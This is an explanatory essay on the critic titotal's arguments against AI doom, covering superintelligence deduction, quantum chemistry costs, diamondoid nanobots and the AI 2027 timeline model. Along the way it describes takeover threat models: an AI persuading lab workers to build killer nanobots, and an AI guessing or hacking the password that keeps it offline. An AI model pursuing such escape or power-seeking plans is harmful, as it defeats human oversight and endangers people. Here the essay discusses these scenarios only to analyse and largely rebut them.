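# How titotal argues against AI doom

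## Who is titotal, and how do they examine a claim about AI?

titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist who has written since at least 2023 against the idea that advanced AI will probably kill or permanently subjugate humanity. They call this idea AI doom. By their own account they hold a PhD, work on nanoscale simulations (computing how small collections of atoms and electrons behave) and give mostly to global health charities. They also declare themselves sceptical of both AI extinction risk and "big R Rationalism", the intellectual movement in which much of the worry about AI grew up. Their essays appear on Substack and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where many of the readers disagree with them.

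LessWrong is the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who want to reason better, often using probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the doom argument, founded the site, which grew around a long series of blog posts called the Sequences. Effective altruism (EA) is an overlapping movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Because EA ranks causes by the lives at stake, it is hard for its members to rank anything above preventing human extinction.

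### The argument they oppose

People state the case for doom in many ways. The version titotal writes against goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence is coming. Developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly every mental task a human can. That AI or its successors will improve until they far outdo the best humans at nearly all of those tasks, which is what "superintelligence" means.
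2. Its goals could be anything. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not care about people at all.
3. Most goals reward seizing power. Under instrumental convergence, agents with very different goals find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staplers both do better if nobody can switch them off.
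4. It would win quickly. A superintelligence would outthink its opponents, perhaps with a weapon nobody had foreseen, before they could organise a defence.

titotal mostly leaves orthogonality alone as a statement about which minds are possible. What they dispute is the inference from it: developers do not draw an AI at random from the space of possible minds, they build it and select it for being useful. Much of their effort has gone into the claim of a quick victory. It is the target of their essays on whether a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from a falling apple and on whether it could build deadly nanobots. A long critique of *AI 2027*, a much-read forecast published in 2025, goes after the claim that superintelligence is close.

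### Working habits

In a typical post, titotal takes one claim, often one that its author made in passing, and follows it through the technical literature until they can tell whether it holds up. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* began from a phrase of Yudkowsky's, "diamondoid bacteria". When a LessWrong reader complained that the post did nothing to settle the larger disagreement, titotal replied in the comments that they had never offered it as a debunking of AI risk as a whole, only as an investigation of one method Yudkowsky had put forward. This narrow focus lets readers check the result, but it also lets someone who believes in AI doom reject the nanobot scenario without changing their mind about doom.

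They tell readers how far to trust them. At the top of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) stands a "confidence level": titotal works on nanoscale simulations and so understands most of what the post covers, but is no specialist in it and cannot promise perfect accuracy. On machine learning they claim familiarity and no more. The label is a small joke at the community's expense, since rationalists head their posts with an "epistemic status" and titotal thinks "confidence level" would do just as well. (Some LessWrong readers disagree. An epistemic status can also tell readers where a belief came from, for example that it is standard textbook material.)

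titotal asks experts about subjects they don't know well enough themselves. They knew the theory behind the nanotechnology proposals but were less sure of the laboratory side, so they emailed Philip Moriarty, a professor at the University of Nottingham, who answered all their questions. They have since urged everyone else to consult experts too, because they have seen EA projects fail for reasons that an outside expert could have pointed out in an hour or two.

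They also involve the people whose work they are checking. In 2024 the EA Forum held a debate on whether spare money should go to global health or animal welfare, and much of it relied on cost-effectiveness figures from the research group Rethink Priorities. titotal rebuilt the calculations, with people from the original post taking part, and separated the factual disagreements from the moral ones. JWS (2024), a forum regular who gives out mock annual awards, named titotal's post the best of the year and remarked that anyone could have done it, but titotal put in the effort.

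When judging the state of AI, titotal distrusts arguments based on headlines, because enthusiasts can always find a breakthrough to cite and sceptics a failure. They prefer to pick one field, find out what people in it use AI for, and check again later to see what has changed. They tried this in their own field by counting the talks and posters that involved machine learning at a conference of about 250 people.

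### Why doom estimates run high

titotal thinks the argument for doom is weak, yet many intelligent people on these forums accept it. In 2023 titotal attributed this mainly to "founder effects", a term from biology. When a few individuals start a new population, their unusual traits stay common among their descendants, even if those traits were rare in the population the founders left. titotal did not argue for this explanation at the time, but two essays from 2024 supply most of the reasoning.

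In *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA/rationalist community*, published that July, titotal first used surveys, donation pledges and forum subscriptions to estimate that the two movements had about 10,000 people, then doubled the figure to be generous. They also assumed that the community had a median IQ of 128, a guess by the blogger Scott Alexander. Even then, it would contain only about one in 10,000 of the people in the developed world who score above 130. More than half of the respondents to a LessWrong survey worked with computers, yet titotal estimates that the community makes up 0.13% of American software engineers.

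titotal argues that a consensus on LessWrong that the Sequences are largely right is poor evidence that they are, because people who liked them stayed and people who thought them nonsense gave up after a few posts. They compare this to an imagined forum for clever religious people. One survey found that 21% of physicists believe in God, which on titotal's figures comes to some 4,200 physicists in the United States alone. The forum could recruit hundreds of them, poll them and find that 95% believe, but the result would show nothing about whether God exists. titotal adds that the consensus on LessWrong is not evidence against the Sequences either.

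The best reply came from LessWrong readers who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. One of them called titotal's advice to catch up on the existing literature first "way too strong", because reading takes time away from working on the problem. Another pointed out that alignment is young and has far less worth reading than an established branch of physics. Millions of clever outsiders are no help with a question that hardly any of them have worked on. titotal partly concedes this, naming longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now) and wild animal suffering as areas where EA has most of the talent, because it invented them or works on them almost alone.

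But only part of the doom argument consists of such material. Chemists and physicists have spent decades studying what molecules can be made to do and how far to trust a simulation, so the headcount is evidence against the community on those questions. It is much weaker evidence on what goals a trained AI will end up with.

titotal (2024), in *Motivation gaps*, deals with a different filter, the one that decides which arguments get written at all. Someone who thinks AI may kill everybody has an obvious duty to spread the word, raise money and prepare answers to objections. Someone who thinks it won't has no duty of any kind, and shrugs. titotal compares this to religion: Christians knock on doors and atheists don't, so a man who waits at home to hear the other side will wait a long time, and when he goes looking for it he finds rude jokes on Reddit. On titotal's figures, AI safety had about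 half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time staff, against roughly no organisations devoted to scepticism. The people who do bother to attack the idea tend to act out of fear, dislike, politics or a wish to be funny, and their work is often hostile and lazy as a result. A newcomer who compares the two piles of writing will come away believing in doom whether or not it is true.

titotal does not conclude that the side with less motivation must be right. The people who worried about the ozone layer were the motivated side, and they were correct. What titotal recommends is asking how strong the sceptics' case would look if they too had a hundred full-time advocates, and giving good sceptical articles more of a boost than equally good articles from the other side. They admit this would benefit them personally.

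The highest-scored reply, by the forum user Larks, denied that motivation works this way. Larks argued that people who do careful work on AI risk would not start writing hit pieces if they lost their funding, and that paying the angriest critics would not make them rigorous. In Larks's view, careful work comes from people who care about getting things right, and early advocates of AI safety did it even though it hurt their income and reputation. Another commenter, Jason, defended a weaker version of titotal's claim, in which motivation is necessary for careful work but not enough to produce it. That version seems right, and it is enough to explain why good sceptical writing is rare. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that, with so much money in AI, plenty of people already have reason to want these worries kept out of politics. titotal had expected corporate money to arrive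 eventually. Greenblatt also allowed that such people might do better to ignore the subject than to publish careful rebuttals, in which case good sceptical writing would remain about as rare as titotal found it.

One piece of evidence in the essay avoids both filters. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) regardless of their views on AI, and paid them to study the question and discuss it with people who were worried. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk was much lower than that of EA insiders. This doesn't show which group is right, but it suggests that not everyone who hears the arguments arrives at a high estimate.

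titotal's account of their own motives is unusually frank. Annoyance at certain prominent figures plays a part, they write, but the main thing is that debunking strange claims is fun. They had not earned a cent from it by then, and at times it had harmed their mental health. The admission matters for anyone reading the rest of their work, because the claims that are most fun to take apart are the extravagant ones, and the case for doom may not rest on those.

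In June 2026 they added an explanation that needs no founders and no bias. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the "optimizer's curse". Anyone who estimates many uncertain quantities and then picks the largest will tend to pick one they have overestimated. In titotal's simulation a researcher assesses 100 threats to humanity. The true probabilities follow a power law in which a danger ten times as likely to cause extinction is about ten times as rare. The researcher's estimate of each threat is

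$$\text{estimate} = \text{true probability} \times 10^{e},$$

where *e* is a random error from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About two thirds of the estimates therefore land within a factor of 100 of the truth. Over thousands of runs, the threat that came top typically looked like a 1% risk and was really about one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of 60,000.

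Nearly all of that factor comes from the assumed size of the errors. The largest of 100 draws from such a bell curve is usually around 5, and ten to the fifth power is 100,000. With a standard deviation of 1, the overestimate falls to roughly a hundred. titotal based the value of 2 on how widely experts disagree, which is a reasonable stand-in for error but not a direct measure of it. titotal also conceded that the case for the power law, borrowed from things like earthquakes and terrorist attacks, is not very strong. As usual, they said they were no expert, thanked the people who had looked the article over, published the code and asked for rebuttals. The curse is a good reason to distrust whatever tops a list of speculative dangers, but it doesn't show whether AI in particular ranks high by luck.

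### Reception

titotal's posts score well for a critic's on the forums they criticise. *Motivation gaps* reached 219 points on the EA Forum, where readers vote posts up or down. On LessWrong, titotal has 376 points for the *AI 2027* critique, 327 for an experiment on how much material advantage a weak chess player needs to beat a strong one, 161 for the nanotechnology post and 152 for the falling-apple post. The general arguments about what future AI will be like scored lower. A 2023 essay on why AI will not pursue a single goal regardless of the consequences got 5 points, and one on why AGI may be many specialised systems stitched together got 9. titotal being little known at the time can't fully explain the low scores, because the falling-apple post came before both essays. LessWrong readers seem to prefer the posts in which titotal tests something.

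In *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, Vasco Grilo (2024) collected the summaries of eight of titotal's posts for the EA Forum and called them great. When a reader asked where to start, Grilo ranked seven, with an essay on rival AIs fighting one another first and the nanotechnology post last. Grilo thought the nanotechnology post was a great investigation, but that its lessons carry over less easily because it examines one specific threat.

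The most common complaint from the other side is related. A LessWrong commenter on *The bullseye framework*, the 2023 essay in which titotal combined their arguments into a single case, called it clear and well argued but said it was "eating away at the edges" of the argument for AI risk. The commenter wrote that titotal had made good points for a later arrival of AGI and a lower chance of doom, but that plenty of people already accept both and are still very worried.

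## Can enough intelligence replace experiments and long calculations?

In "That Alien Message", a short story from 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence would need far less evidence than human scientists do. He wrote that if it were hooked up to a webcam, it would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, after watching an apple fall for just three frames. A single frame could be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass. This matters to the case for doom because an AI that can work out nearly everything by reasoning alone has little need for laboratories, helpers or time, and its opponents get little warning.

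titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the frames don't contain the information. They took Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would put Newton's law of gravity near the top of the AI's list, and that the apple and the grass would give general relativity a decent probability. That is somewhat stronger than the original, in which general relativity is only under consideration, perhaps behind Newton. But titotal had a fair reason for reading it strongly. A monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and an AI can do nothing with a theory it has no grounds to believe.

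### Three frames of a falling apple

titotal allows that the AI could learn a good deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle shift further than those at its edge, which hints at a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could suggest acceleration. After that the returns shrink fast, because once the AI knows how the apple falls, another 2,000 frames of the same thing add almost nothing.

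No frame shows that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side drop at the same rate and don't drift together, which looks like evidence against Newton to anyone who has never heard of the Earth. The apples do attract each other, but very weakly. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times 0.1\times 0.1}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{N}.$$

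Dividing by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². After ten seconds, each apple has moved 1.3 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. After three frames of ordinary video, about a fifteenth of a second, each has moved less than a thousandth of an atom's width. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times harder.

(titotal's own figure for the acceleration is ten times too low, apparently because they forgot to divide by the mass. They also have the apples colliding after five days in a vacuum, when about 30 hours would be enough. Neither slip makes any difference to a webcam.)

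To guess that all objects attract each other, the AI would have to suppose that there was something off-screen about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Many other explanations fit the pictures just as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on some hidden property like electric charge. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between balls in a room in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a purpose-built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. The classic evidence was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal then admitted that both pictures in the post were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

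titotal argued that anyone programming a simulated apple would leave out general relativity, since simpler rules give the same picture with less computation. The best objection in the LessWrong comments was that this confuses a speed prior, which favours hypotheses that are quick to compute, with a simplicity prior, which favours those that are short to state. (A prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before looking at the evidence.) Programmers round positions to a fixed number of digits without concluding that space itself is discrete. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and a mind used to curved geometry might find them as natural as Newton's law.

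titotal gave some ground here. General relativity could well be the simpler theory for someone who already knew Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant, as Einstein did. An AI with three pictures knows neither. The commenter then declined to defend the three-frame claim, saying that it might be an overstatement and that nothing they cared about depended on it.

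Other commenters thought titotal had imagined a clever physicist instead of an ideal reasoner, one that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives more weight to shorter ones. They argued that the laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte, while a photograph holds megabytes, so it would contain more than enough data. Another commenter pointed out that the hypothesis must also describe a camera, a planet and an apple to predict the picture. That takes far more space than the laws do, and a reasoner that penalises length might save some of it by choosing stranger physics. Someone else suggested starting from the apple's colours, because the spectrum of hot objects led physicists to quantum theory. titotal answered that a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, which isn't enough to reconstruct a spectrum.

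A follow-up post on LessWrong, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, supports titotal and suggests that even titotal may have overstated how many possible universes three images could rule out. That seems right. Proposals in 2026 to train an AI only on physics from before Einstein and see whether it finds relativity would test a different question, because the AI would start with Maxwell's equations and centuries of astronomical records. titotal has never denied that an AI could get from there to relativity much faster than people did.

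### The cost of an exact answer

In the sequel, *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (May 2023), titotal points out that a real AI can look up general relativity on Wikipedia. The obstacle there is the time it takes to calculate anything with the laws of physics once you have them, rather than missing information as before.

Most of titotal's field comes down to one equation, Schrödinger's, which describes how electrons behave. In units that make the constants disappear, it reads

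$$\left[-\tfrac12\sum_i \nabla_i^2+\sum_i V(\mathbf r_i)+\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{|\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_j|}\right]\Psi(\mathbf r_1,\dots,\mathbf r_N)=E\,\Psi(\mathbf r_1,\dots,\mathbf r_N).$$

The terms in the bracket describe the electrons' motion, the pull of the atomic nuclei and the repulsion between each pair of electrons. *E* is the energy. The wavefunction Ψ gives a number for every possible arrangement of all *N* electrons. The repulsion term makes it impossible to solve for each electron separately.

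Each electron has three coordinates. With a coarse grid of 10 points per coordinate, the wavefunction takes 10³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so the computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. (titotal's next example, titanium dioxide, is wrong in the detail. They give its repeating unit 1,000 electrons, but the common form has 76. That still means 10²²⁸ numbers.)

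Density functional theory (DFT), the standard way around this, replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, meaning how much electron there is at each point in space. Walter Kohn and his colleagues showed in the 1960s that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density. The density has three coordinates however many electrons there are, so the same coarse grid needs 1,000 numbers. In practice, the computer solves for one electron at a time, each moving in a field that represents all the others, and repeats this until the density stops changing significantly. The calculation also needs a term for the subtler ways in which electrons avoid one another. An exact formula for this term exists in principle, but nobody knows it, so physicists use approximations.

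To show what the approximations cost, titotal used the band gap, a range of energies that no electron in a material can have. It sets the colour of an LED and makes transistors possible. The cheapest approximation, LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform soup, and it often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. A method called GW handles the interactions far better, but its cost grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons instead of the third. titotal's rough comparison assumes a 128-core computer and ignores other differences between the methods:

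| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

In the 2006 results that titotal cited, even the GW method got the band gap of diamond wrong by 8% and that of zinc oxide by 11%. No method that titotal knew of could guarantee 1% accuracy for an arbitrary material.

The 10⁸⁴ figure rules out storing the whole wavefunction on a grid, but a band gap is a single number, and there may be an undiscovered way to calculate it accurately with little computing. titotal insists that mathematics limits the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time. It surely does, but they concede that nobody knows where the limit lies. They also didn't rule out help from machine learning, and they later tracked its progress in their field.

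Several LessWrong readers challenged this argument. Proofs that a kind of problem is intractable usually concern the worst case, and a particular instance can be easy. Protein folding also looked hopeless until DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from data, without solving the underlying equations. One commenter remarked that Magnus Carlsen doesn't play mathematically perfect chess, but they would still expect to lose to him. Chess engines are an even better example, since they beat every human without coming close to solving the game.

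titotal replied that success on one problem says little about how hard another is, and that AlphaFold was about 90% accurate, not 99.9%. How much this matters depends on the job. A chess engine gets to see the board again after every move, so small misjudgements rarely pile up. Someone designing a machine on paper, with no chance to test the parts, gets no such correction. If the machine has ten parts and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole thing works about a third of the time.

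titotal's other example is a password. Suppose that an employee has chatted with an AI for a week, and has also set the password, of up to ten characters, that keeps it off the internet. Could the AI guess the password first time from the chat alone? It can do better than chance, for instance by favouring English words if the employee is a native speaker. To squeeze more out of the chat, though, it would have to work out how likely the employee was to type each message under each possible password. That takes a model of the employee's brain, and then of everything else that affected their mood that week, such as the weather or an angry boss. Now suppose the AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. titotal's first cat came from another owner, who had already named it, so the AI would need to know how a stranger named cats twenty years ago.

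One reader said they had tried to guess about ten passwords in their life and got two of them on the first try. Another pointed out that a real AI would look for a bug in the software instead, and titotal agreed that hacking was the smarter approach. But the cat example has little to do with computing power. As with the apple, the fact the AI needs isn't in the data, so it has to go and get it. titotal reaches the same conclusion about computation. They argue that an AI would have to run experiments, which take time and which other people might notice, but not that it could never do these things.

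### Diamondoid nanobots

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario involves hardly any experiments. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds better machines and eventually "diamondoid bacteria" that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. titotal split the plan into five steps and put the chance that at least one of them cannot be calculated above 99%. They thought fooling the laboratory would be easy, designing a working factory out of proteins in the first few tries unlikely, and predicting the weapon's effect on every human body close to hopeless. They said this was a guess. The objection about human bodies is weaker than it looks because, as a commenter noted, working nanobots could make botulinum toxin,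 which is known to kill.

Four months later, titotal examined whether the machines themselves were feasible. Diamondoids, in the usual sense, are small cages of carbon and hydrogen with the structure of diamond, the simplest being adamantane. Diamondoid mechanosynthesis would build such structures by pressing reactive molecules into place one at a time, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes them and lets them collide at random. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, and in the early 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to make it work. They hoped to sell nanofactories by 2030. In 1999, Yudkowsky had guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

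titotal went through one of the collaboration's simulation papers in detail. Its goal was to put a single pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and take the tool away. Nothing at this scale can simply grip and let go. titotal compares the job to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand off. The DFT results were mixed. The tool was stable on its own, but two tools that met would fuse together, and a tool could also tear hydrogen atoms off its neighbour and ruin itself. Putting the carbon down was easy. When the tool pulled back, however, the state with the lower energy was the one in which the carbon came away with it. In simulations of the movement a germanium tip failed four times out of five and a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper found that the germanium tip worked every time, which titotal thought odd, though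 they didn't feel qualified to judge it.

Only one group tried the experiments. Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham professor whom titotal consulted, said that his group's ten months of work on diamond had produced a few blurry images. The microscope's tip has to be sharp down to the last atom, and it often gets damaged. On silicon, a researcher can repair the tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the tip has to be moved to a metal sample, restored there and brought back. Flat, clean diamond is also difficult to prepare. Simulations of the tool had predicted none of these problems. The group switched to silicon and did better, but the diamond project was over, and its careful tool designs had no practical use.

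titotal concluded that nanofactories were about 20 years away from being "20 years away", and at least 60 years off at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. They found nanotechnology based on DNA more promising. Bacteria, they observed, have the advantage of actually existing.

### Carbon on silicon, 2025 and 2026

The field has since revived. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, has worked around the tip problem by inverting the microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat sample. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the moving part is a flat silicon chip, and tall molecules scattered over the sample serve as tips. Each molecule produces an image of the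 chip and can also transfer atoms to it. When a molecule is used up, the operator moves to a new one.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used molecules with an adamantane core, one germanium atom and a pair of carbon atoms at the end. They stripped hydrogen from two spots on the chip, brought the molecule closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, and pulled away. The carbon pair ended up in the right place in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They drew an X out of nine pairs. They added a second pair on top of the first to make a four-carbon chain, which worked in 45 of 49 attempts, and then built another chain beside it with an 84% success rate.

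On bare silicon, the same kind of tool was much less reliable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the germanium with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, and the new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The company is trying to commercialise the method and hasn't released the data behind the paper.

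These results are somewhat awkward for titotal, who in 2023 called the research "fairly dead" and wrote that placing a single carbon pair had proved too hard. Placing a pair on silicon now works more than nine times out of ten. But titotal also said that a new technique might revive the field, and that silicon might have served the original project better than diamond.

The same experiments support them on calculation. Whether the carbon stays on the chip depends on which of two bonds breaks first. Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, about 1% apart, and the bond they calculated to be slightly stronger is the one that usually breaks. A simulation of the whole movement predicted the transfer, but finding out how often it works took hundreds of trials.

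This is still a very long way from a factory that copies itself. The machine places two atoms at a time, in a vacuum a few degrees above absolute zero, and has not done so on diamond. titotal assumed the 2023 pace of progress when estimating a minimum of 60 years. That minimum now looks too confident, though "decades" may well be right for human researchers.

### Would superintelligences be faster?

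Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, told titotal that what mattered was whether a million superintelligences could build some very powerful kind of nanofactory in a few years, not how fast human researchers worked. He put the chance of that at about 50%, a figure he admitted he had made up, and the chance of its being diamondoid at 5%. titotal thought it more than 95% likely that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible in some material, but not that anyone could invent it that quickly.

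So titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed less about physics than about how fast experiments can go. titotal argued that AIs using human laboratories would work at human speed, and that people would have to build any automated ones first, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with an obedient country might manage it in one or two. The Ottawa results don't settle this, but they suggest that much of the work is finding out which surface and which tool work well, and more automated microscopes would speed that up.

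titotal also clashed with Yudkowsky himself, who had talked of "covalently bonded equivalents of biology", machines as far beyond living cells as diamond is beyond flesh. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the strong kind. titotal objected that biology already has them. A protein is a chain of atoms joined by covalent bonds, and the weaker forces mostly decide how the chain folds and what it sticks to. They added that the difficulty of explaining science to the public is no excuse for getting it wrong. Yudkowsky doubted that titotal could write anything that would work for a general audience, and restated his point as one about strength: designed machines could be much tougher than cells and could tear them apart. titotal was right about the chemistry. The restated claim is more plausible, since the bonds in diamond run in every direction and a folded protein is flimsy by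 comparison, but it is no help in building the machines.

Many readers thought the doom argument didn't need nanobots, and one suggested that highly engineered bacteria would do. Another compared the situation to a passenger who keeps saying that the ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the passenger says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. This reader's point was that the passenger may be right, but everyone else should now be a little less worried. The reply was that the passenger had really been predicting sabotage all along, and the boilers were only an example.

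The first commenter's argument is slightly stronger. Yudkowsky had offered the nanobots as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and titotal gave good reasons to think they aren't one. That removes a vivid example of how a superintelligence could win suddenly and completely, but it has very little bearing on plans that rely on existing biology. titotal had already granted this in May 2023, when they called an engineered virus a better plan than nanobots and asked for someone to study it in the same way.

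## How does titotal test claims about the speed of AI progress?

In 2023, Kokotajlo's million superintelligences were a thought experiment. In *AI 2027* (2025), he, Alexander and three others described in detail how such machines might arrive. In their scenario, an AI company automates its own coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, although their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. Almost a million people visited the website.

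titotal had meant to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail. But it kept spreading, and they saw people base life decisions on it. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, left the story alone and went through the model behind its dates, which is only about 300 lines of code.

### A forecast built on time horizons

The model predicts when somebody will build a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. It starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AIs against skilled people on programming and AI research tasks. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour.

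Each forecaster picked the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Eli Lifland chose ten years because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work. The model then extends the trend from 15 minutes, the best horizon in early 2025, until it reaches the chosen horizon. Both gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and roughly 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

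If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then *N* doublings on the second curve take

$$T\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{N-1}\right)=10T\left(1-0.9^N\right).$$

As *N* grows, 0.9ᴺ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time. With the model's central value of 4.5 months for *T*, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. In terms of the time *t* in months, the curve is

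$$H(t)=15\ \text{minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58}.$$

When titotal asked a calculator for the horizon in 2030, which is past the 45 months, it returned −2542 − 11372*i*.

The starting point hardly matters on the superexponential curve. Twenty doublings take 8.8*T* and thirty take 9.6*T*, so an AI that starts with a horizon about 1,000 times shorter is delayed by only 0.8*T*, or less than four months. A Reddit user tried a more extreme change, replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. In the full simulation, which mixes several curves, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, though the median was 2035. On the superexponential curve alone, reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten doublings, or 29 months, from 15 minutes and about 46 doublings, or 45 months, from 15 nanoseconds. Shortening the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion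 therefore adds 16 months. On an ordinary exponential, where every doubling takes 4.5 months, it would add more than 13 years.

Nobody would expect an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon to double it every 4.5 months, and the authors only meant the curve to apply until it reached the threshold. titotal accepted that an equation can be useful for a while even if it eventually breaks down. But the exercise shows how much the result depends on *T* and on the 10% reduction. If the reduction were 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% figure.

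### Why this curve?

titotal found four arguments for superexponential growth in the write-up and thought all of them weak. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. That points the other way, because if older models sat unreleased for longer, the true gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower. Another was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, against seven months for 2019–2025. A recent jump might be a one-off, or a move to a faster but steady rate.

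The most interesting argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this because an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job needs somebody with experience. Neither side had a measurement to settle the question. (Under the model, the later jump takes about 60% as long as the earlier one, which makes it 40% easier, not 60% easier as titotal wrote.) The forecasters themselves only half endorsed the fourth argument, that a superhuman AI should have an infinite horizon.

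The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. It applies this speed-up to every curve, so even the "exponential" one eventually becomes superexponential. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards in time, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of how much AI had helped researchers was 3–30%. With the speed-up included, the central superexponential curve didn't match METR's past data.

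The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated version, which first estimates when AI will match the best humans on a test called RE-Bench. The write-up fits a curve to past scores to find the date, but the code never uses that curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell well outside the range that the fit had given. titotal at first complained that the authors had left these dates out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. titotal had a stronger objection to a graph that two of the authors had shared as a picture of the forecast, because no version of the model had produced it.

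The most widely applicable part of the critique is a set of six curves. titotal argued that someone could defend each one as a fit to METR's 11 data points, but did not endorse any of them.

| Assumption | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
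| The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The data alone aren't enough to choose between these. Anyone who prefers one must argue for it on other grounds, and titotal thought *AI 2027* had failed to do so.

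### Replies and revisions

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered the same day. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped the argument about release dates, accepted that the RE-Bench step might be better left out, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. But they maintained that there was a serious chance of superhuman coders by 2027, and that the rest of their model still put it above 10% even without any built-in superexponential growth. Their main disagreement with titotal was about method. titotal wants a model to rest on data or a strong theoretical argument, and distrusts extra parts that have neither. Lifland thought a forecaster should make a best guess about every factor that matters, because a factor left out of the model still affects the outcome.

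The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to titotal's framing. titotal had called *AI 2027* a "shoddy toy model" that nobody should base life decisions on. On the EA Forum, Ben West asked which less shoddy model people should use instead, since they have to decide somehow. Another reader welcomed any alarm about AI that went viral, however rough the model. JWS answered West that a bad model can be worse than none, citing an economics paper that helped justify austerity in Europe before other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet. titotal's own advice was to choose plans that hold up however AI develops. Lifland mostly agreed, but pointed out that the advice was hard to follow without some idea of how likely each outcome is, and that titotal had not given a probability for AGI by 2030. That complaint is fair, because a plan for 2030 looks very different if the probability is 1% than if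 it is 20%.

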